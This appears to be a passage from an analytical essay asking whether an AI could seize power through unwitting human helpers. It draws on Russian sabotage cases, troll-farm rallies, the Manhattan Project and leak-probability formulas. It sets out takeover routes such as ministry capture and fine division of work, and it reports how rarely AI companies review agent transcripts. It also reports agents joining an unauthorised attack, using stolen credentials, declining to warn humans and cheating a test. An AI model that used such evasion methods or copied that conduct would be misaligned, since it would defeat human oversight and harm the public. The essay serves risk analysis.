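In April 2024, a Ukrainian refugee in Lithuania, whom Yaffa calls Anna, collected a bag from a locker at Vilnius station as a favour to an old acquaintance and put it in a closet. Three days later, a Telegram user called Warrior2Alpha asked her to photograph the contents. She opened the bag and found a toy car with a bundle of wires taped to its box, several phones and a pair of vibrators.

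Anna grew uneasy, partly because Warrior's profile included a pistol and a Russian flag. She told her sister, whose friend in Ukrainian law enforcement alerted the Lithuanian authorities. If Warrior had been able to check the bag himself, Anna might never have looked inside.

Counterterrorism police replaced the contents with harmless copies, hid a GPS tracker among them and told Anna to carry on. She returned the bag to the station and sent Warrior a picture of the locker receipt. He thanked her. From hundreds of miles away, he could not tell that the police had switched the contents.

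The tracker led them to Daniil Bardadim, a seventeen-year-old Ukrainian, who confessed to planting a firebomb in the Vilnius branch of IKEA. He had not followed all the instructions from his handler, an account called Q. Q had told him to wear a motorcycle helmet inside the shop, but Bardadim thought this would look ridiculous, so he sent Q a picture of a helmet from the internet and went without one. He also bought half the fuel Q had asked for and left one device instead of two. Someone he took to be Q later asked him why.

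The AI would have similar trouble with the student and his box. It could demand live video or hire someone to check on him, but that person would be another stranger who might talk.

Bardadim's recruiter in Warsaw, an older man from his home town, had the advantage of being able to meet him in person. He offered Bardadim the work at a meeting in a McDonald's, after telling him to leave his phone in the car, much as the officers do at the lodge. The conversation was not recorded, but Bardadim could describe the man's beard, pockmarked skin and gold chain.

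After Bardadim's arrest, the recruiter had to run. He could not enter Belarus because he was on a blacklist, and he could not board a bus to Slovakia because his passport did not match the booking, so he paid an acquaintance to drive him. The driver listened to his phone calls on the way and later repeated them to investigators. An AI in the same position could have abandoned the account without having to travel.

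### The submarine commander's parcel

In July 2024, firebombs hidden in parcels ignited at Leipzig airport, near Warsaw and in Birmingham. Lithuanian prosecutors blamed Russians with links to military intelligence, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russians with spy ties behind 2024 parcel explosions in Europe, Lithuania says* (2025). Many of the helpers took orders from strangers on Telegram, but some moved a parcel as a favour to a friend.

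For *Crossing NATO Lines*, Flis, Gielewska and colleagues interviewed a businessman in St Petersburg who had once served on a Soviet submarine. He said his former commander wanted someone to take a package of massage pillows from Riga to Vilnius. The businessman asked a friend in Latvia, whose son is his godson. When the package needed moving again, a relative said, the friend was suspicious and at first refused, but gave in because of who was asking. He denies knowing that it contained anything except pillows.

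An AI has no long-standing personal ties. It might impersonate someone who does, but that person's friends could phone them to check. The historian Eleni Braat, in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, argues that agents and double agents want trust and gratitude from their handlers as well as money. An AI can write a grateful message, but it cannot offer the trust that comes from knowing someone for thirty years.

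A message may be enough to get someone to do a small job. European officials have praised the Telegram channels run by former members of the mercenary group Wagner, who "know their audience", according to The Moscow Times (2026). Current AI models can also write in the style their readers like. Lacking a body probably hurts an AI most when it needs a powerful person to join the plot knowingly.

### How far up the police got

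The number of arrests varies widely between countries. According to Dragonfly figures reported by Cole, from January 2022 to August 2026 the Baltic states made 89 arrests across 100 incidents, while Germany, France and the United Kingdom together made 69 across 210. Finland and Bulgaria each had 24 incidents and made no arrests. Some incidents involved drones, ships or hacking, which have not led to arrests, and some authorities pursued suspects harder than others.

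The Baltic states may have solved fewer than 89 per cent of their cases, because police may arrest several people over one fire. About 90 per cent of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person. If each solved incident produced three arrests, the Baltic states would have solved about 30 per cent of their cases and the three larger countries about 11 per cent.

The authorities foiled few of the known plots. An earlier version of ICCT's count, summarised by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, listed 110 incidents up to July 2025. The authorities had foiled 21 of them, or 19 per cent, compared with about half of the American extremist crimes that Jensen and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough because the Russian list includes much less serious acts, and intelligence agencies may have kept other foiled plots secret.

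Nobody seems to have calculated how often investigators reach the handlers. A European intelligence official told Yaffa that at least three levels usually separate a recruit from a Russian officer. In the connected arson and parcel cases of 2024, which are among the most thoroughly investigated, the police had much more success reaching the helpers than the people giving the orders.

| Level | What investigators found | Outcome |
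|---|---|---|
| Couriers and arsonists | Names, routes and Bardadim's confession | Bardadim got three years in prison; police held at least seven suspects in the parcel case |
| Bardadim's recruiter in Warsaw | His name and his escape route as far as Vienna | He disappeared |
| The Telegram account "Jarik Deppa" | A Russian man with a history of smuggling charges | Reportedly in Azerbaijan and wanted in Poland |
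| The Telegram account "Warrior" | Conflicting accounts of who ran it | No reported arrest |
| Russian military intelligence | A list of more than 300 people, mostly officers | Beyond the reach of European police |

Accounts differ on who "Warrior" was, which is surprising after an investigation involving nine countries. Schwirtz and Goldman (2026), in *The Ex-Taxi Driver at the Center of Russia's Shadow War*, report that Western officials identified him as a former taxi driver in the southern Russian city of Krasnodar. Sources told Flis and colleagues that someone at military intelligence headquarters in Moscow ran the account. Perhaps both are right and several people used the name. Investigators attributed the campaign to Russian military intelligence without agreeing on who had typed the messages.

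Catching a helper was still very useful. A Polish minister told Yaffa that Bardadim's arrest led to the investigation that linked a huge fire at a Warsaw shopping centre to Russia. If Bardadim had not gone back to Vilnius for another bag, the IKEA arson might never have been explained. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, noted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that Europe had been relatively slow to see the incidents as one coordinated campaign.

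Like the fraud data, the case lists leave out incidents that investigators failed to attribute. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but ICCT lists only 15 Russian-linked incidents in Germany over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but nobody knows how many because the authorities rarely identified the perpetrators.

The lists also leave out the more careful recruits. The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that talk of disposable agents ignores those who have not yet been identified and are moving on to harder tasks. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 known agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations, so presumably most of those had avoided being caught at least once.

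### A criminal, a spy or an AI?

An anonymous offer of work reveals little about who is making it. A Dutch official, quoted by the news site Hvylya, said that such offers are not labelled as coming from Russia or Iran. A German security source told OCCRP's reporters that recruits often cannot tell whether they are working for organised criminals or a secret service. An AI could also be behind such an offer, though probably few detectives would consider that possibility first.

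Much of the evidence that tied "Warrior" to the taxi driver concerned his life before the sabotage, when he had less reason to be careful. Schwirtz and Goldman report that researchers and security officials connected the driver's phone numbers to Telegram channels that sold fake identity papers and equipment for stealing cars. Other people had saved his number under "Aleksei" and a make of car. A leak by rival hackers then linked him to the name "warriorkillnet".

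An AI has no personal history like a human suspect's, but it may have left other traces, such as a server bill, a provider's record of its requests or phrases repeated across its messages. To link an online account to an AI, investigators would have to find the computer that sent the messages and show that a model had written them. They would then have to show that no person had told the model to write them.

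Ruling out a human director is by far the hardest part of showing that an AI directed a plot. Instant replies at four in the morning prove little, because a criminal can use a chatbot to write the messages. The account that recruited Valeri Ivanov was called "Privet Bot" and had automated menus, but OCCRP concluded that a real person was probably answering. The best evidence of an AI director would be a full set of logs in which the agent adopts the aim without being told to. Without those logs, the police would have only a computer that anyone might have been using.

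Even a careful investigator might wrongly blame a person, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that police examine 1,000 anonymous recruiting accounts, 10 run by AIs and 990 by people. They can trace 9 of the AI accounts and 198 of the human ones only as far as a rented server. If they assumed that a person ran every account they couldn't trace further, they would be right about 96 per cent of those accounts but would miss 9 of the 10 run by AIs.

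Investigators can also be too quick to name a familiar culprit. When three electricity transformers caught fire in Poland, Paulina Piasecka, a Polish academic who studies this kind of sabotage, told everyone it must be the Russians. She told Yaffa that she later read the technical reports and concluded that a heat wave was responsible. Investigators could easily blame a familiar culprit for the front company in the ministry story too, and the AI behind it, unlike a heat wave, might try to keep them from discovering the mistake.

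### When someone has to hold the building

Russia's recruits have burned warehouses, filmed railways and left coffins near the Eiffel Tower. A November 2026 paper from the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that Russian-linked sabotage in Europe had risen 16 per cent in a year, but concluded that the campaign had failed to make European governments abandon Ukraine, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Strangers hired online can clearly damage a country, but Russia's recruits have not had to run anything afterwards, so it is much less clear whether such people could help anyone govern.

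Yaffa reports that Russian military intelligence used its own officers when it attempted an armed coup in Montenegro in 2016, and that they failed. This was before Russia lost so many officers to expulsions, so it may be weak evidence of what Russia would do now. But taking over a ministry by force requires people who will arrive together, obey the same commander and stay when the police surround the building, and someone who has been promised $300 in cryptocurrency will probably leave.

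Soldiers are better at this, but they expect orders from officers they know. An AI might forge a general's order, perhaps with a copy of his voice, and the forgery might work until somebody called him. To control soldiers for longer, the AI would need a real general. He would have to know that he was seizing power, even if he was wrong about who was advising him, so at least one person would knowingly take part, and probably many of his officers would too.

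A proxy campaign that ends in force would therefore become visible at about the same point as a human coup. People would see military trucks and understand that a coup was under way. They would be less likely to identify the AI directing it, because the general on television would appear to be in charge, as he usually is in a human coup.

Signing an order is different, because officials do it every day. In the ministry campaign, the deputy minister signs licences that he has the legal power to sign, possibly in public. Gaining economic control can attract just as little attention. Contracts and share purchases also need signatures, and human allies could hold the property, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Whoever directs such a campaign might never have to reveal it. The same is true of the officers' plot, which aims at the same licences, so having no body gives the AI little advantage in avoiding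 detection here.

Having no body would put the AI at a disadvantage if somebody resisted. A new minister might dismiss the deputy, or a court might cancel the licences. The officers could then threaten the judge in person, but the AI would have to hire someone to do it, and police know how to investigate threats. The AI could avoid that risk by accepting the loss and trying again at another ministry.

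## Who would inform on an AI whose helpers do not know the plan?

Any of the eleven plotters at the hunting lodge could tell the police the whole plan, but perhaps nobody in the AI's campaign could. The consultants know only about a reorganisation, the student about a box, and the members of the online group about their electricity bills. The police could question all of them without learning that anyone wanted to control the ministry.

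Tips expose more workplace frauds than any other method, but a tip has to come from somebody who has learned something, thinks it is wrong and knows whom to tell. If an AI divides the work finely enough, none of its helpers learns anything worth reporting. This is probably the best reply to the claim that an AI's bid for power would be easier to detect than a human plot.

Most tips about terrorist plots came from bystanders, not conspirators, but often the bystanders could find something only because a plotter knew the plan and let it slip. The grandmother who exposed her grandson's plan to bomb a school could read it because he had written it down. The student who carried paper across town for the AI didn't know its plan, so even if his grandmother read every message on his phone, she would learn only about the errand.

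The AI probably needs more helpers, however, because someone who doesn't understand a plan can do only small pieces of it. Suppose each of the eleven plotters has a 3 per cent chance of giving the plot away during the year. The chance that at least one does so is about 28 per cent. If the AI has sixty helpers, and each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of noticing something odd and persuading somebody to look into it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26 per cent, so the AI is hardly safer. With twenty helpers, the chance would be under 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a lot depends on how much an ignorant helper can notice.

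### Odd requests, absent employers and generous pay

A helper might wonder why a client wants something done so strangely, why he has never met his employer, or why the pay is so good. Anna, the refugee in Vilnius, became uneasy when a stranger asked her to photograph the contents of a bag. The retired official in the ministry story receives $3,000 a month for suggesting a few names, and he has been in government long enough to know what such payments usually mean.

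An AI could remove some of these clues by paying the official less and asking him for a routine report every quarter. Many people now work for clients they have never met, so an absent employer is a much weaker clue than it would have been in 1995. Odd requests are harder to avoid, because the AI needs certain things to happen at certain times, and it may not be able to explain why the box must reach the front desk before noon.

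A helper who notices something odd may also not report it. A consultant who finds a client peculiar will usually turn down the next contract and say nothing. The AI then has to find another consultant, but nobody has learned about the campaign.

### Rallies organised from St Petersburg

The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts to influence American politics. Its operators posed as Americans, sometimes under stolen identities, and used servers in the United States, according to a 2018 indictment reported by Fortune (2018). Some pretended to belong to Tea Party groups and others to Black Lives Matter.

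They also wanted real people in the streets. *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* (Mueller, 2019) describes how an operator would message an account's followers about a rally and ask one of the keener ones to coordinate it. The operator usually said they could not attend because they had another engagement or were elsewhere in the country. The operators then sent journalists to the coordinator, who became the public face of the event. An AI could use the same method and the same messages.

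The coordinators believed they were helping fellow activists and often wanted the rally anyway, so they had little reason to feel used or ask questions. Even odd requests did not always put people off. VICE's *How Russian trolls screwed with America, according to the Mueller report* describes how the operators persuaded Americans to walk around New York dressed as Santa Claus in a Trump mask, which may not have seemed especially suspicious during an election campaign.

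Mueller found dozens of these rallies, the earliest in November 2015, according to The Daily Beast's *Russian Trolls Had More Boots on the Ground Than We Knew*. They continued after the election. The Hill's *Mueller identified ‘dozens’ of US rallies organized by Russian troll farm* reports that thousands of people attended one march in New York. Facebook announced in September 2017 that it had found accounts linked to the agency, and reporters at The Daily Beast then traced rallies to them. By then the deception had lasted about 22 months, and no coordinator seems to have exposed it.

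This describes the ministry's online group well, but the rest of the campaign less well. A supporter who attends a rally gives up an afternoon, but a consultant who puts her name to a reorganisation, or an official who recommends someone for a senior post, risks their reputation and so has more reason to check who is asking.

### A prank at the airport

On 13 February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show.

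Men using false names had recruited the women separately. The women said the men had paid them for several weeks to play similar tricks on strangers in places such as shopping centres and hotels. An instruction to rub liquid on a stranger's face would normally alarm anyone, but by February they were used to it. An AI could accustom people to odd requests in the same way, probably with more patience.

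The airport's cameras had recorded the attack. Police arrested Huong when she came back to the airport two days later, and Aisyah the next day. Four North Korean men whom police suspected of organising the killing had flown out of the country within hours.

It is not certain that the women were unwitting. Malaysia's police chief said they knew the liquid was toxic, and part of his evidence was that they went to wash their hands. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019 and accepted Huong's guilty plea to a lesser charge a few weeks later, so the trial ended without a verdict on what the women had known. But a trained assassin would probably not have gone back to the scene.

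If they were telling the truth, their ignorance kept the plan secret until the killing and then made them very easy to catch, because people who do not know they are committing a crime do not plan an escape. They could also describe the men who had hired them to the police. A helper of the AI could give the police only messages and an account name.

### The research centre with a manager who did not exist

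In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America that it called Dark Clark. The campaign is the closest case to the front company in the ministry story. The Russians ran an organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented manager, Mia Clark. Lautman (2026) describes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* how the operators used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work.

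The researchers thought they were working for a centre that studied Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. They interviewed experts and wrote reports, and the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. OpenAI concluded that the staff had "conducted research tasks in good faith" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But OpenAI was looking at the operators' use of ChatGPT, and a researcher who had doubts about Mia Clark might not have told her.

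The same operators, posing as education officials, emailed schools in Lima and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators said that some schools did so and sent back photographs. They exaggerated some of their successes, so the number of schools is doubtful, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. A teacher might have wondered why the authorities wanted to honour Bandera, but schools receive many instructions, and this one seemed to come from people entitled to give it.

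At least one of the operators' fakes was circulating by March 2026, about seven months before OpenAI reported the campaign. The operators, not the researchers, gave the operation away by using ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Some of these reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians were running the centre, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026).

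An AI director would not need to write reports to impress superiors, because it would have none. It would still need notes about its staff. If it kept them on its own server, its front company might last longer than Mia Clark's did.

As far as the public record shows, the people deceived in these three schemes did not expose any of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because schemes that the first recruit reports to the police rarely become famous. Anna did raise the alarm, and the main difference may be what she found. She found a bag of wires, which is frightening even to someone who has no idea what it is for. The ministry campaign consists almost entirely of work like the article about the Indian diaspora, which frightens nobody.

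### How well did the Manhattan Project keep its secret?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known attempt to keep a secret by dividing the work. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom knew only their own jobs. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women turned dials to keep needles in the right range without knowing they were separating uranium. In August 1945, *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen people in the country had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. Together, they would be less than 1 per cent of the workforce.

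The public learned of the bomb on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced that the United States had dropped one on Hiroshima. Dividing the work had kept its purpose from the workers at Oak Ridge for almost three years, on a far larger scale than the ministry campaign would need.

It did not stop people from noticing that something was going on, even if they did not recognise what it was. In 1943 Truman, then a senator leading an investigation into military spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The Secretary of War asked him to leave it alone, and he did. In March 1944, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press* came home from New Mexico and wrote about a secret city run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. He repeated rumours about explosives and about a beam that could stop aircraft engines.

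The leaks that mattered came from people who understood the work. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Keeping workers at Oak Ridge ignorant could not have prevented this, because somebody had to design the bomb. In a proxy campaign, the AI can do the equivalent of the physicists' work itself. It would then have no helper who understood the work and could leak it as Fuchs did, which is an advantage over every sizable human plot.

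The project also had help that an AI would lack. The war gave it cover, censors asked newspapers not to write about atomic energy, and a cabinet minister could tell a senator to stop asking questions. If a reporter became curious about the front company, the AI could at most reply to him.

On the other hand, the AI's helpers would not know there was a secret to keep, whereas the workers at Oak Ridge did, and posters all over the site reminded them. The student might tell his friends about the box, and a consultant might list the ministry on her website. They would leave more for an investigator to find than sworn conspirators would, even if no single remark gave the plan away.

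### Would a helper know that an AI was writing?

A helper who discovered that the client was an AI would have something worth reporting, but people are now bad at discovering this. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people correctly distinguished AI-written text from human writing only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50.

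Conversation does not seem to help people much in spotting an AI. In an experiment published in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, and then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human character, people picked it over the actual person 73 per cent of the time. A year of conversation would give an AI far more chances to make a mistake than five minutes did, but the retired official, unlike the participants, has no reason to look for an AI.

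In a longer test, from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without the participants' knowledge. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The AI wrote more than 1,700 comments, which the researchers checked before posting. Some came from a plain version of the system, and others from a version trained on comments that had changed people's minds. A third version tailored its arguments to the person's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from the person's earlier posts.

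The AI supported its arguments by posing as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Users of the forum credited its accounts with changing their minds more than 100 times. In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that no user had raised the concern that AI might be writing the comments.

The users' silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forum's rules discouraged people from accusing one another of bad faith or of using AI. Reddit also said later that it had detected many of the accounts itself. Its software had apparently flagged them as suspicious without anyone recognising the experiment. The users found out because the researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told everyone else on 26 April. An AI seeking power would presumably not disclose its plan to the moderators.

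The members of the ministry's online group would find coordinated AI accounts even harder to spot than a single one. He and colleagues point out that each message can look natural while the coordination appears only in the overall pattern, which no single member sees. In their simulation of an online discussion, the change in opinion lasted after the AI accounts left, provided the accounts had stayed long enough. The simulated people were also AI models, so the result is weak evidence of how real customers of an electricity company would behave. AI accounts in a real group would also leave behind old posts that somebody could study.

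Even a helper who realised that an AI was writing to her might not think it mattered, since many honest businesses let AI answer their email. The consultant would probably assume that a busy client was using a chatbot, not realising that there was no client.

### Would one copy inform on another?

Any of the AI's own copies could inform on it, because they know the plan even if its human helpers do not. All but the smallest campaigns would probably use many copies at once, with one writing to the consultants and another running the online group.

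There is a good argument that a plot among copies of an AI model would be quite unlike a conspiracy of thousands of people. If 1,000 people know about a plot and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, somebody will almost certainly report it. If 1,000 copies of one AI model all made the same decision, the chance of a report would stay at 1 per cent. Involving several different models would make a leak more likely, but a handful of models might still agree more easily than thousands of people could.

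Real copies are not quite that uniform, because they see different information and work on different tasks. The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence of how they behave. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the unauthorised message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. The attackers included copies of two models.

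The investigators found one agent that decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another refused to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Others had doubts but continued, including one that reasoned that its task was impossible and that its "peers" were "doing it".

They also searched the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a human. Between three and six agents had considered it, but none had done it. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another considered notifying somebody but concluded that there was "No user" to tell. None of them looked for a way to report. Some instead took their concerns to the message board, which was used by the same agents they were concerned about.

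The AI model the investigators used for this search may have missed some cases, but a successful warning would have been hard to overlook because someone at OpenAI would have received it.

People are not necessarily far better informants than AIs. In Brazil, two of the three commanders refused to join the plot to keep Bolsonaro in power, but neither seems to have gone to the police. The larger difference between the commanders and the agents is how many refused. Bolsonaro could not go ahead without the army, whereas the one agent's refusal hardly affected the others.

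A few agents even agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, after others told them the results would help hundreds of their peers. One was reluctant to lose its remaining time but appears to have decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. An investigator would probably struggle to persuade an agent like that to inform on the group in exchange for a deal.

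The same agents did once stop short of deceiving a person. One had found email credentials and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data. It asked the board for permission, another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent complied. This is mildly encouraging, because a proxy campaign consists largely of social engineering, but it is less so given that the agent in the AI Security Institute's test invented several people to put pressure on someone.

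Other agents might report more than these did. One OpenAI researcher noted that these agents had been trained to work together in some situations, which could explain part of their loyalty. They also had no obvious way to contact anyone. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model often took drastic steps, including emailing journalists and the police, against users who seemed to be doing something terribly wrong. It did so when it had the tools and instructions to act boldly. In those cases, however, the AI was informing on people, and it may not be as willing to inform on its own copies.

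A developer could give its agents an address for reports and train them to use it, but it would then have to decide which reports to believe. If a hundred agents accused one another of plotting, the staff might not be able to tell which were right, and a plotting agent could make accusations too. For now, a developer will probably learn more by reading its agents' written reasoning than by waiting for them to report one another.

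### When somebody has to know

Some steps are too unusual for the people taking them to stay ignorant of the plot. In Turkey's coup attempt of July 2016, according to Turkish officials, a major in the army's aviation branch went to the intelligence service on the afternoon of 15 July and said that he had orders to help abduct its chief that night. The plotters had needed a helicopter crew, so they had to tell the crew what to do. They brought the coup forward by several hours, and it failed.

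Many of the ordinary soldiers sent out that night later said their commanders had told them it was an exercise or a response to a terrorist attack. Some may have said so to avoid prison, but their account is plausible. Officers who know the plan can keep their soldiers ignorant of it for an evening. Once the soldiers see crowds and hear the news, they have to decide whether to continue.

Whether an AI needs people like the major depends on how it tries to gain power.

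| Route to power | Decisive step | Who probably has to understand the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Armed coup | Soldiers occupy buildings and arrest leaders | Commanders beforehand, and their troops soon afterwards |
| Overturning an election | Officials reject the result and security forces back them | Several senior officials and commanders |
| Buying control of a company | Owners sell and directors approve the sale | The executives know that control is changing hands, but perhaps not who is getting it |
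| Capturing a ministry through appointments | Officials make ordinary appointments and sign ordinary licences | Possibly nobody |
| Becoming a leader's main adviser | The leader keeps taking the advice | Possibly nobody |

In the first two rows, the AI loses most of the protection it gets from helpers who do not know the plan. Before the decisive step, while a refusal or a tip can still stop the plan, it has to approach people who have a great deal to lose. It could lie about its reasons, but a general who is asked to remove the president knows enough to report the request.

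Company executives are in between. A director who votes to sell a power company knows somebody will control it afterwards, and she has a duty to ask who. The AI could show her a respectable fund with human managers. She could then approve the sale in public without suspecting a plot, and if she later became suspicious, she would report the fund.

If the general went to the police, he might be able to name only the retired colonel who recruited him. The police could stop the coup, but the AI might remain free to look for another general.

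The cases in the last two rows are the dangerous ones for anyone who relies on informants. The deputy minister can sign licences all year without learning anything he could report, as long as every licence looks normal. If the AI needs a licence for a site that has failed its inspection, an official will want to know why he should sign it, and the answer could make him the campaign's first informant.

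## Do speed and scale hide a campaign or expose it?

An AI could finish a campaign faster than people could, which should help hide it because its helpers would have less time to notice something odd. But the AI could also do far more in that time, and each extra email or payment might leave a record, so scale should help expose the campaign. Which effect is larger depends on how often people talk and how often somebody reads the records.

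### How long can people keep a secret?

The best-known formula for this comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to know whether a faked moon landing, for example, could have stayed secret. He assumed that leaks happen at random, independently of one another, and that a single leak exposes the plot. If N people know the secret, and each has a chance p of leaking it in any given year, the chance L that it has come out after t years is:

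L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a year. Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year and multiplies it by t to get the average for the whole period. If that average is x, the chance of no leak is exp(−x), which is about 37 per cent when x is 1.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

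| Secret | People he counted | Years until it came out | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a mass surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| The Tuskegee study, whose doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He then used the lowest estimate, about four leaks a year for every million people who know the secret, to give conspiracy theorists their best case. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure, but only 125 could keep it for a century. By the same formula, nearly 13,000 could keep it for one year.

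When leaks are rare, the risk of one is roughly proportional to the number of people multiplied by the number of years. An AI that works quickly and keeps its helpers ignorant would therefore run less risk, because Grimes counts only people who know enough to give the plot away. If nobody does, the risk in his formula is zero. Ross argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments from leaks cannot rule out a small plot that never needs to recruit anyone else.

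### What is wrong with the formula

Readers found a mistake within days. When Grimes let the number of plotters shrink over time, his curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equation, but the results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change.

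Grimes's method also has a problem with large groups, because it treats the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can never exceed 1, as if it were the average number of leaks, which can. His answers therefore depend on whether he counts in years or weeks. In 2016, counting in years, he estimated that the chance of 714,000 drug company employees having leaked a hidden cancer cure would pass 95 per cent after 3.17 years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks and estimated only 45 weeks for about 887,000 employees to leak a fake pandemic. The extra people explain very little of the difference.

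The estimates of p are a bigger weakness. In the discussion that nmrqip started, the writer Martin Robbins objected that nobody could get a general figure from three cases, especially when one estimate was more than 50 times as large as the others. Chris Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, replied that three estimates were better than none.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) doubts that Grimes's three cases give a sound estimate of p. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which could make the estimate too high. He also counted everyone at an institution as a plotter, which makes it too low. His FBI figure assumes 500 plotters, but only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at issue. With 28 plotters, p would be about 0.0044, or 18 times as high.

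One leak isn't always enough, either. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also tried to raise the alarm. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Hagen also quotes another philosopher, M Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed these three secrets discovered the schemes without being part of them. This fits the evidence on terrorist plots, where bystanders reported far more than conspirators did.

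Even Grimes's highest estimate gives the eleven plotters at the hunting lodge a 0.27 per cent chance of leaking in a year. Yet about a quarter of recorded coup plots were thwarted before the plotters could act. Leaks may not explain all of those cases, but the formula probably greatly understates the risk of a leak from a small group.

### Adding the records

Grimes leaves out records and helpers who do not know the plan. The formula below adds both, but it is only an illustration, and all of its inputs are invented.

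P = 1 − exp(−(kλT + nμT + Aq))

P is the chance that somebody recognises the campaign as a bid for power before it ends, and q is the chance that a given recorded action reveals it.

| Input | Human plot | AI's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| k, knowing participants | 20 | 0 |
| λ, exposures per knowing participant per year | 0.05 | not needed |
| n, unwitting participants | 0 | 500 |
| μ, exposures per unwitting participant per year | not needed | 0.001 |
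| T, length in years | 1 | 0.25 |
| A, recorded actions | 500 | 50,000 |

The twenty human plotters cause an average of 20 × 0.05 × 1 = 1 exposure. The AI's helpers cause 500 × 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.125, an eighth as many, although they outnumber the human plotters 25 to 1. If q is 0.0002, the records add 500 × 0.0002 = 0.1 to the human total and 50,000 × 0.0002 = 10 to the AI's. The totals are then 1.1 and 10.125, which give the chances in the top row below.

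| q | Chance of catching the human plot | Chance of catching the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 (one action in 5,000) | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 (one in 100,000) | 63% | 46% |
| 0.000001 (one in a million) | 63% | 16% |

The human plot's chance of being discovered hardly changes, because it is mostly exposed by people. The AI's plot goes from almost certain to be discovered to likely to escape detection. The two plots are equally likely to be discovered when q is about 0.000018, or one action in 57,000.

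Speed matters most when few people read the records. If the AI took a year instead of three months, the chance of catching it in the bottom row would rise from 16 to 42 per cent, because its helpers would have four times as long to become suspicious. In the top row, the AI's problem is scale. It could lower its chance of being caught to 68 per cent, about the same as the officers', by cutting its actions from 50,000 to 5,000.

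An AI may not be that restrained. UK AISI describes a model taking a hacking test that a setup mistake had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to get at the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert.

### How often does anybody look?

Figures from AI companies help show which row is the most realistic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have published about the agents working inside them. At Anthropic, software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in a thousand, and people read about 50 of those. People therefore read at most about one transcript in a million. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the internal coding transcripts went to a reviewer.

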